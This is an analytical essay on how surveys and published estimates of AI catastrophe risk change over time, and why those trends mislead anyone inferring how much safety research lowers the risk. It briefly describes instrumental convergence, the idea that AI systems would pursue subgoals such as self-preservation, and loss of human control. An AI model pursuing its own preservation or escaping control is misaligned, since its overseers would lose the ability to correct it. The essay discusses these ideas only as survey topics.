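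The record for 2025 is more mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed predictions by 421 people for the end of that year. Their median forecasts for five tests of AI ability were very close on two, too low on two and too high on one. One of the forecasts that was too low was for a test of cybersecurity skills, where the median was 62% and the best score was 82%. They expected three leading companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. These people already expected rapid progress, and half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030.

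ESPAI respondents have sometimes erred in the other direction. Between 2022 and 2023 they brought forward their dates for 21 of 32 specific tasks, and the average change across all 32 was one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 were given later dates in the later surveys than in 2016. A tendency to expect too little progress is therefore clearer in the last few years than over the whole period since 2016.

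Forecasters began moving their expected arrival dates earlier only recently, so this shift would hide a benefit from research in the same years that most of the research took place. If they move the date half a year earlier every year, which is slow by recent standards, and the true k is 5%, their risk estimates would rise by 2.5% a year. Anyone applying the formula would then conclude that safety research was making AI more dangerous.

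### Do people who expect AI sooner see more risk?

Among respondents at the February 2026 summit of existential-risk leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The correlation was −0.25, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. Differences in expected dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly zero to almost −0.5.

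The correlation can be converted into a rate, but the rate is unreliable. The middle half of the dates ran from 2031 to 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about 3.7 years if the dates followed a bell curve. The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Someone who expected AGI one year later would then, on average, give a risk estimate about 1.6 percentage points lower, which is about 5% of the mean estimate of 34%.

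This may not be the slope of R(T). Unlike a survey trend, it comes from a single moment, but it compares one person's risk for 2031 with another person's risk for 2036. People who believe that AI is advancing very fast may also believe that it will be hard to control, and would give a higher risk than their colleagues for any launch date. That would produce a correlation even if everyone thought k was zero. The sampling error alone also allows any rate from zero to about 9% a year.

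### Questions with a fixed end date

The shrinking horizon of a question about catastrophe by 2100 has a predictable effect on the answers. If the hazard is a constant h per year, the right answer in year t is

p = 1 − exp(−h × (2100 − t))

When h is 0.1%, this gives the fall in the earlier example, from 8.1% in 2016 to 7.1% in 2026, which is an apparent k of 1.2% a year.

Even a number this small could lead a planner to make a serious mistake. In the worked example of Binder's model, a planner who took k to be 1.2% would wait about eighty years, but if k is actually zero, the right policy is to launch immediately.

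When the hazard is low, the mechanical fall each year is roughly one divided by the number of years left. For a question ending in 2100, it was 1.2% a year in 2016, will be about 2% in 2050 and will reach 5% in 2080. The fall becomes large sooner when the end date is closer. Carlsmith's estimates ran only to 2070, so the mechanical fall between them was already about 2% a year, but he still more than doubled his estimate.

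A constant hazard describes AI risk poorly, however, because most people expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of very capable systems. The 2023 ESPAI allows a more realistic example. Respondents who answered in terms of fixed periods gave HLMI a mean probability of 18% within ten years and 55% within forty. Someone with these beliefs who thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, whenever it comes, would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2063 at 5.5%. If HLMI has not arrived by 2033 and the person has learned nothing else, the chance that it arrives by 2063 falls to 44%, and the risk estimate falls to 4.4%. The apparent k is about 2% a year, even though this person believes that research makes no difference.

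If the person instead comes to expect HLMI earlier, more of the possible arrival dates fall before 2063 and the estimate rises. Over short periods, this effect can dominate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". Earlier expected arrival dates may have contributed to that assessment.

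The 2022 tournament, the long-running Metaculus questions and the summit survey all used 2100 as their end date. Repeating any of them after four years should produce risk estimates up to about 5% lower, simply because less time would remain before 2100. An analyst would need to correct for this fall before looking for an effect of research.

### Research and other reasons for a fall

Even if expected arrival dates stayed the same and the question had no end date, R(T) could fall for reasons unrelated to safety research, such as regulation, less competition between developers, or the discovery that AI is easier to control than people feared.

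Suppose someone lowers their estimate of the risk from a launch in 2040 from 20% to 15% over four years, an apparent k of 7.2% a year. They say new laws alone would have lowered the risk to 17%. The laws then account for about 4.1% a year and research for the other 3.1%. In Binder's example, a planner who used the full 7.2% rate would wait for the risk to fall to about 1.4% before launching, while one who used the 3.1% rate would launch at a risk of about 3.1%.

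Often there is no correct way to divide the credit. A method for detecting deception in AI systems might cut the risk by a quarter, but only if companies use it, and they might use it only if a law requires them to. In that case, neither the method nor the law would achieve anything without the other.

The effect of competition also depends on which developers pause. If every developer pauses, competitive pressure may ease and R(T) may fall even with little research. But if only the most careful developer pauses, a less careful one may catch up, and the risk may rise even though the careful developer's researchers are making progress. If k is 5% and competition adds 5% a year to the risk, a survey would show no trend.

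Risk estimates also depend on which kind of AI companies end up building, but forecasters mostly learn this only once. A forecaster in 2015 might have given equal chances to two kinds of system, one with a 30% risk and one with a 10% risk, for an overall risk of 20%. If the forecaster then learns that companies are building the safer kind, the estimate halves. If this happens over five years, the apparent k is 14% a year. Waiting another five years would not halve the risk again, because the forecaster already knows which kind companies are building.

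Alarm about AI can also lower the risk by prompting precautions. Someone might think the risk is 20% if nobody acts and 8% if governments and companies take strong precautions, and put the chance of strong precautions at 30%, which makes their overall estimate 16.4%. If a year of public warnings makes them raise the chance of precautions to 60%, their estimate drops to 12.8%, and the formula gives a k of 25% a year even if safety researchers discovered nothing that year.

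There were signs of such alarm in the autumn of 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, reports growing alarm inside the industry and a struggle to turn the warnings into action. Forecasters might raise their estimates in response to the alarm alone, but lower them if they expected action to follow.

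Public alarm about AI is hard to predict. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. Anyone who was counting on public pressure to make AI safer had reason to raise their estimate of the risk that year, regardless of what safety researchers had achieved.

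*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly argues that a decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. Hearing that the figure used to be 25% doesn't help much either, unless the decision-maker knows why it fell and whether a delay would lower it further.

### Forecasters who are not consistent

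One possible defence of using trends is that real people do not follow the martingale rule exactly. If forecasters forget to count future research, they will lower their estimates as it happens, so the trend will provide some evidence about k.

In the extreme case, people answer as though AI were about to arrive with today's safety methods. The forecaster from the worked example would then say 30% in 2020 and 24.6% in 2024, and the formula would correctly give 5% a year. A person who counts some of the coming research would show a smaller fall. If c is the fraction they count, and their arrival date stays fixed, then

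apparent k = (1 − c) × k

If the apparent rate is 2% a year, k could be 2% if people ignore future research, 4% if they count half of it, or 20% if they count nine-tenths. Nobody has measured c, the share they count, for questions about AI catastrophe, and it probably differs between a superforecaster who spends months on a question and a researcher who answers it in a minute.

Studies of other forecasts show that people can revise their estimates too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions by more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the estimates moved 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty could justify. The same people tended to revise too much on one event after another, so this seems to be a lasting habit.

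Estimates that move too much also tend to drift back towards 50%. Most estimates of AI catastrophe are below 50%, so they would drift upwards and make k look lower than it is. The effect is probably small, because for a 10% estimate that typically changes by five percentage points in a year, 20% excess movement implies an upward drift of only about 0.05 percentage points. Estimates of AI catastrophe also may not move in the same way as those in that study, whose forecasters found out within a few years whether they had been right. Nobody can find that out for a question about human extinction.

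A second kind of inconsistency could produce a trend that looks like steady progress. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) use an experiment and data from betting and financial markets to show that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If forecasters react too little to a major discovery at first and make up for it later, that one discovery could lower their estimates for years. Suppose a discovery should reduce someone's estimate from 20% to 10% at once, but each year they close only 30% of the remaining gap. They would say 17% after one year, 14.9% after two and 13.4% after three. The formula would give annual rates of 16%, 13% and 10% for those three years, even if researchers had achieved nothing since the discovery.

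When respondents to a large survey see different news, many of their overreactions to weak evidence should cancel out. Overreaction matters more when they all read the same stories, as in the eventful year before the 2023 ESPAI round.

ESPAI respondents may be closer to the extreme case than to the consistent forecaster, because their median risk estimate stayed at 5% when the expected date of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. People who had only existing safety methods in mind would have no reason to react to an earlier date. If respondents answered that way, a k of 5% should have lowered their typical estimate from 5% in 2016 to about 3.5% in 2023, so the unchanged median suggests that k was lower. But respondents would also have ignored the date if they chose 5% simply because it seemed a reasonable number for an unlikely disaster, and in that case they would have given the same answer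 whether safety research had succeeded or failed.

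## Who answers

Survey results can change even if nobody changes their mind, because different people may answer each time. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. A modest change in who replied could produce that fall.

### Two groups with fixed opinions

Suppose AI researchers belong to two groups. Members of one give AI catastrophe an average probability of 3%, and members of the other, who are more worried, give it 30%. If the worried group makes up 10% of respondents, the overall mean is

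0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.7%

If the worried group makes up 20% of respondents four years later, the mean is 8.4%. The formula then gives a k of −10% a year, even though no researcher's estimate has changed.

Each percentage-point change in the worried group's share of respondents moves the mean by 0.27 points. If the mean starts at 8.4%, a drop in the group's share from 20% to 17% in one year would be enough to look like a k of 10%.

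The median may not move at all. Suppose 30% of the less worried group answer 0%, 50% answer 2% and 20% answer 10%, which gives the average of 3%, and everyone in the worried group answers more than 2%. The median for all respondents is then 2% in both surveys, and it would stay at 2% until the worried group made up more than 37.5% of respondents.

### The dispute over ESPAI's sample

In 2023, 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took the survey. Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply, which would make the results overstate how worried the field is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom.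 Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took the survey and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she usually does when strangers ask her for extra work. She guessed that people who reply are more often junior or keen to be heard.

One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) said that some medical journals expect response rates above 60%, because a low rate can make the results very biased.

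In a reply published in October 2025, AI Impacts cited an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but suggested a rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. The ESPAI invitation did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could have seen at most three pages, only the last of which mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts calculated that even if the 5% who left early were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median estimate would still be 5%.

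The most persuasive figure comes from respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as the whole sample's. People who have barely considered the question are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to raise the alarm. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject a great deal of thought. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the other respondents did too, so the median would stay at 5% after excluding that 10.3%.

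Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Some groups replied much less often than others:

| Group | Approximate reply rate, relative to the average | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% | Same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as academics |
| Women | 66% | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
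| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | No clear difference |
| People from Asia | 84% | Median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for Europe and North America |

Women make up about a tenth of the researchers. If their answers averaged five points lower than men's, correcting their share would lower the overall mean by less than 0.2 points. Correcting for region would raise the mean, because people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates and replied less often.

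The reply shows that a small, committed minority did not create the 5% median, but it doesn't rule out a milder bias across the whole field. In the forum discussion, Christiano thought it plausible that worried researchers were about 1.5 times as likely to reply as others, roughly the size of the largest demographic differences, but found a factor of three implausible. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, slightly under half of all researchers held that view, and the true median was a little below 5%. A difference that small would hardly matter to someone asking whether AI researchers take the danger seriously.

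### Small biases and large trends

Even a small bias in the estimated level of risk can hide a year's change in it. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts thinks such motives might explain at most about a tenth of refusals. If a tenth of the 85% who did not reply stayed away because they thought the risk was zero, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the true mean in 2023 was 8.2% instead of 9%. The median would still be 5%. But if that boycott had begun after the previous survey, it would have hidden the effect of a year's research with k at 9%.

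Christiano argued that non-response interferes less with comparisons over time. He is right if the bias stays the same. If worried researchers are r times as likely to reply as others, then

observed odds = r × true odds

where the odds are the number of worried researchers divided by the number of others. A constant r cancels out when an analyst compares the odds in two surveys, but a change in r looks like a change of opinion.

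A change in who replied could by itself explain why the published share of researchers giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. This would happen if the true share was 38% in both years, and these researchers were 1.5 times as likely as others to reply in 2022 (r = 1.5) but equally likely in 2023 (r = 1). If people who answered below 10% gave 2% on average, the same change in r would lower the mean from 14% to roughly 11.5%, about half of the published fall. The rest would require a further loss of people with very high estimates, or a real change of opinion.

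Nobody has measured r for 2022 or 2023, and several things that could affect it changed between those years. ChatGPT had made the future of AI a common topic of conversation, which may have attracted researchers with ordinary views who would previously have ignored the invitation. The 2023 invitation also linked to the results of the 2022 survey, which eventually mention extinction, while the 2022 invitation linked only to a page that described the 2016 survey without mentioning extinction. Following the newer link might have made a reader more or less willing to reply.

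AI Impacts' evidence about people who leave the survey early also applies much better to 2023 than to 2022. According to Grace and colleagues, only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished. Of that year's 738 participants, 179 gave no answer on extremely bad outcomes. If all 179 would have answered 0%, the true mean in 2022 was 10.6%, and about two-thirds of the later fall disappears. Surely not all of them would have answered 0%, and many may have left before they saw the question, but enough answers are missing to affect the comparison.

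The move from two publication venues to six probably matters less. Authors from the original two still made up 58% of the people who opened the 2023 survey, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions were very similar to everyone else's.

The field's growth affects the longer comparison with 2016. In 2022, AI Impacts invited about 4,300 people, a random half of the authors at the two conferences, so the full pool was about 8,600. The 2016 survey received 352 replies at a response rate above 15%, which means fewer than 2,400 people were invited. The pool had therefore probably more than tripled by 2022. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area of AI, so more than half had probably entered it after the first survey.

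Seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes in 2023, which suggests that newcomers did not bring very different opinions. However, the senior researchers in 2023 were only those who had stayed in the field and were still publishing. Nobody knows how researchers who published in 2016 but have since left would have answered.

Surveyors could check for bias by paying a random group of researchers much more to respond and, if more of them did, comparing their answers with everyone else's. AI Impacts suggests something similar. But more money may not raise the response rate. Grace wrote that offering $100 in an earlier trial had, if anything, lowered it.

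### As familiarity spreads

Researchers may also become more familiar with arguments about AI risk between surveys. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. The response rate to Field's emails was about 10%. The survey asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas and how much they agreed with statements about AI, but didn't ask for probabilities.

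Many experts did not know basic ideas in AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that others overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

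Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism about AI risk. But the correlation between familiarity and concern is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers, and worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Safety researchers may have produced some of the correlation, because they learn safety terms as part of their job. Their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

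ESPAI shows a similar pattern. Respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues likewise warn that concern may have led people to think about the subject.

The meaning of any trend depends on whether learning about the subject makes people more worried or worried people are more likely to learn about it. This example uses 9% and 5% as the average estimates of informed and uninformed researchers. If learning makes people more worried, and the informed share grows from 20% to 60% over ten years, the overall average rises from 5.8% to 7.4%, an apparent k of −2.4% a year. Estimates would then rise because the arguments had reached more people, even if the danger stayed the same.

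Suppose another 20% of researchers, with typical estimates of 5%, learn the basic ideas over five years without changing their estimates. The overall average stays at 5.8%, but the informed group doubles in size and its average drops from 9% to 7%. Anyone who follows only informed researchers, hoping for better judgment, will see that drop, and the formula will give a k of 5% a year.

Field also gave respondents one of four short passages, including warnings about advanced AI and an ordinary news article for comparison. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to distinguish from chance. This is mild evidence that information alone changes few experts' minds. However, a short passage shows little about the effect of years of exposure, and the newcomers in the Harvard audience became more worried after an hour.

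### Who becomes a safety researcher

People who think AI poses little danger seldom make a career of reducing it, and safety researchers who come to think so have a reason to leave the field. A survey of safety researchers can therefore miss people whom the research has convinced that the danger is small.

In a hypothetical field, half the researchers put the risk at 10% and half at 30%, for an average of 20%. Over five years, research halves the risk and everyone notices, so their estimates fall to 5% and 15%. If they all stay, the average is 10% and the formula correctly gives a k of 14% a year. If those who now say 5% leave to work on something else, the average among the rest is 15%, and the formula gives only 6%.

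As safety research becomes an ordinary career, people may join for the salary or the technical problems and think catastrophe less likely than the field's founders did. The average estimate would then fall even if the research had not reduced the risk.

The 2026 summit of existential-risk leaders led to an argument about whom such a sample represents. After the results were published, one critic objected that the organisers had invited mostly people from a single intellectual circle, which the critic thought accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also complained that the organisers had encouraged guests to read memos by prominent members of that circle before giving their opinions.

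One of the organisers agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people with certain beliefs, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading them. The dispute over the memos was mainly about which dangers deserve more money, so the choice of guests is the more serious problem for the risk estimates.

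The missing groups might not all shift the average in the same direction. Other commenters mentioned academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development, who tend to be very worried. They also mentioned people who work on AI's present harms, who often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. If the summit's average of 34% represents 30% of the field and the other 70% average 15%, the field's average is about 21%. If the others average 50%, it is about 45%.

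A second survey at a later summit would have the same problem. The organisers might invite more campaigners or more academics for good reasons unrelated to measuring a trend, and this could change the average estimate by several points.

### Who publishes a number, and when

Personal statements come from researchers who choose to publish an estimate, not from an invited group, and journalists decide whose estimates to report. Field illustrates the disagreement among experts with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who puts it near zero. Someone whose estimate is 3% has less reason to announce it than either of them, and journalists have less reason to report it.

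The timing of statements also causes bias. Hubinger, Nanda and Christiano all gave figures in the autumn of 2026, during the public alarm caused by an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction that September. Their estimates may well have been sincere and careful, but a list of published estimates would contain more high numbers from that autumn than from a quiet one, even if opinion had not changed.

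In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, half always put the risk at 2% and half at 20%. In a quiet year, ten from each half publish their estimates, and the average is 11%. The next year, after a public scare, ten of the less worried researchers and forty of the more worried ones publish. The average rises to 16.4%, and the formula gives a k of −40% a year.

Following one person's estimates removes this problem only if they publish on a fixed schedule. Someone's estimate might fall steadily from 20% to 10% over ten years, a k of 7% a year, but jump by ten percentage points for a few weeks after each alarming event. If they publish only in those weeks, their first figure will be 30% and their last 20%, which gives a k of 4% a year.

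People also have more reason to publish a second estimate when it differs from the first. Carlsmith briefly announced that his had risen from 5% to more than 10%, but a researcher who reconsidered the question and stayed at 5% might not have announced anything. Collections of published revisions will therefore tend to leave out people whose estimates stayed the same.

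## How the question is worded

Changing a few words in a question can alter people's answers as much as several years of successful research would. Suppose one wording produces answers w times as high as another. If a surveyor uses the higher-scoring wording first and the other one n years later, the formula will overstate k by

ln(w) / n

A new wording that raises answers by a fifth would add 4.6 percentage points a year to k measured over four years, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

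### Three versions of ESPAI's extinction question

Besides its question about extremely bad outcomes, ESPAI asks directly about extinction. Every version of this question begins "What probability do you put on" and ends with, or continues to, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions name different causes, and one of them adds a time limit:

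| Version | Cause | Time limit | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | "future AI advances causing" | none | 149 people, median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 people, median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | none | 162 people, median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 people, median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances causing" | "within the next 100 years" | – | 655 people, median 5%, mean 14.4% |

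The survey software gave each respondent one version at random. No version tells people to assume that advanced AI will arrive, so the answers also depend on whether they expect it to.

Grace and colleagues call the results for the two years very similar. The mean for the broad version rose slightly (k = −2.7% a year), and the mean for the control version fell slightly (k = 4.7% a year). But only about 150 people answered each version in 2022, so these rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are about −23% to 18% a year for the broad version and −14% to 24% for the control version. Both intervals exclude the 38% a year calculated from the "extremely bad" means, but both are consistent with either rapid progress or none.

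The median is 5% for the broad version and 10% for the control version, but a consistent person would give the broad version a probability at least as high as the control version. The broad version covers loss of control as well as other ways AI could destroy humanity, such as someone using an obedient AI to design a plague.

The versions were assigned at random, so the people who saw the control version could have been more worried to begin with only by luck. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 means differed in the same direction. The wording almost certainly caused the difference, but random assignment can't show how.

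Perhaps naming a cause brings a story to mind, such as AI systems escaping from their developers, and a danger that people can picture feels more likely. Or some respondents may have thought the question was how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control AI. Someone who sees a 30% chance of losing control, and a 30% chance that this would lead to extinction or disempowerment, should answer 9% but would answer 30% if they misread the question this way. A surveyor could test this by asking for the two probabilities separately.

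The medians also exaggerate the gap. Of the 661 people who saw the control version in 2023, 51.4% answered 10% or more, and the median would have dropped below 10% if ten of them had answered less than 10% instead. If k is 10%, research would take less than two years to lower the mean from 19.4% to 16.2%, but seven years to halve the median.

AI Impacts uses the different versions of the question to support its claim that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or more. If people give at least 5% for the next 100 years, they presumably think the risk is at least 5% over all time. By the same logic, people who put the risk from loss of control at 10% should put the risk from all AI advances at 10% or more, but those who saw the broad version gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts' claim still holds because it is only a lower bound, but an estimate of k needs more precision.

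The gap is even larger when the same people answer two different questions. Nearly everyone who saw one of these versions in 2023 had also divided 100% among five outcomes of HLMI. They gave "extremely bad" a mean of 9%, but the mean across the three extinction versions was about 16.6%. The survey gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so one would expect the 9% to be the higher figure. People may drift towards an equal 20% for each outcome when they fill in five boxes, and towards 50% when they weigh one disaster against everything else. With k at 10%, research would take six years to produce a difference this large.

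### What counts as disempowerment

The word "disempowerment" may account for some of that gap, since people can expect humanity to lose power without expecting the result to be extremely bad. Attendees at the February 2026 summit of existential-risk leaders read the word in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive, leaving out those in which people deliberately hand over power to a successor species with many of the same values. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

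Suppose everyone in a group of attendees gives extinction an 8% chance, a loss of control in which human values disappear 7%, and a loss of control in which those values survive 20%. Their answer to the summit's question is 35% if they count any loss of control as disempowerment, and 15% if they count it only when human values disappear. If half the group reads "disempowerment" each way, the mean is 25%. Two years later, perhaps after a popular essay has used the word in the narrower sense, only 40% still use the broader one. The mean drops to 23%, an apparent k of 4.2% a year.

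AI Impacts lists this ambiguity among the weaknesses of ESPAI. Some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments, and "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does. Separate questions about the two would help, though respondents would still have to decide what "disempowerment" means.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to settle such matters before its 2022 tournament. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that the organisers spent about six months on definitions, and mentions three pages on what would count as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The organisers had found that earlier writing defined AI risk as anything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. It is reasonable to ask people who will spend months on a tournament to read three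 pages, but a researcher who has set aside fifteen minutes for a survey probably won't read them.

The threshold for a catastrophe can matter even more than the definition of disempowerment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts assess 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They thought 18 of these each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. The study's examples of such outcomes were more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses.

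In the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel's median estimate was a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress was rapid, but "catastrophe" in that question meant instead the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. The two results are compatible, but a reader who saw only the word "catastrophe" might think the danger had fallen by 90% in about six months.

### Percentages and odds

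The largest effect of wording appeared in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 2%.

In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a fair coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. They then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1-in-X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

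The two medians for AI differ by a factor of 600,000. If k is 10%, research would take 133 years to reduce the risk by that factor.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so nobody can tell which mattered more. One commenter on the institute's announcement suspected that a list of very unlikely events had lowered the answers. Another expected the format to matter by itself, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. A new experiment could separate the two effects by showing some people tiny probabilities as percentages and others everyday probabilities as odds, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die.

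A member of the institute's staff thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still transform the results. Karger notes that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Most estimates of AI catastrophe are well below 20%.

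The experiment suggests that researchers who answer 5% in ESPAI may really mean something tiny, but AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0% or 1%. If 5% meant less than 1%, it would be unclear what the many answers of 10% or 50% meant. People who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, and have had more chances to compare AI with other rare disasters, also give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of people who haven't. AI Impacts knows of only one observation of the effect, and even if the effect is real, the lower answers may not be more reliable.

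These arguments make it unlikely that the 5% median is an illusion. AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but says this hardly affects the mean. That is true when estimating the level of risk, but less so when estimating a trend. If a fifth of respondents entered 1% when they meant one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the mean by 0.2 percentage points. That is small compared with a mean of 9%, but about as much as the mean would change in a year if k were 2%.

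The format matters far more when you average each person's ln(p₁/p₂). One respondent who switches from 1% to one in a million affects that average as much as thirteen people who halve their estimates.

In its advice on presenting risks to the public, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for probabilities below 1%, but warns against comparing figures in the 1-in-X form. Some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Following this advice, a survey could ask how many times out of 10,000 a catastrophe would happen. It could also show the answer as a percentage, so that respondents could check that it was what they meant.

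### Asking without mentioning extinction

In Scientific American's article on ESPAI, critics object that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI might cause it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make the related complaint in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

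For their own survey in June and July 2024, they invited almost 100,000 people who had recently published papers on AI and related subjects, and they analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, putting some answers into as many as three.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
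|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people raised existential risk without being prompted. Adding those who named alignment and control or disempowerment brings the total to at most 8.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention these dangers get in the media and in policy.

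The 3.4% figure does not contradict ESPAI's median of 5%, because 3.4% is a share of people and 5% is a probability. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. ESPAI's respondents had similar priorities when they rated eleven possible dangers in 2023. False information ranked first, and 86% called it a substantial or extreme concern.

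An open question would be a poor way to track the danger over time. Each person names one main worry, so a wave of fake election videos could lead fewer people to name extinction even if nobody thought it less likely. Answers also vary with beliefs about progress. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Because so few people name existential risk, the share in a repeat survey of the same size would have to fall by about a quarter, from 3.4% to 2.6%, to be distinguishable from chance.

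ESPAI allows a partial test of whether earlier questions influence later ones. According to AI Impacts, half of respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction, so researchers could compare their estimates with those of the other half.

### Rounding and the smallest detectable trend

The spread of ESPAI's answers suggests that respondents rounded to numbers such as 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%. In both 2022 and 2023, the middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points for the broad version and 29 for the control version, which would fit ranges of 1% to 20% and 1% to 30%.

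If research lowers the risk by 2% a year, someone who starts at 5% should believe 4.3% after eight years, but will probably still say 5%. The table shows how long the answer would take to change if people start out believing exactly the number they give and later round to the nearest number they are willing to use.

| Change in answer | k at 2% | k at 5% | k at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 4% | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
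| 10% to 5% | 14 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 5% to 1% | 26 years | 10 years | 5 years |

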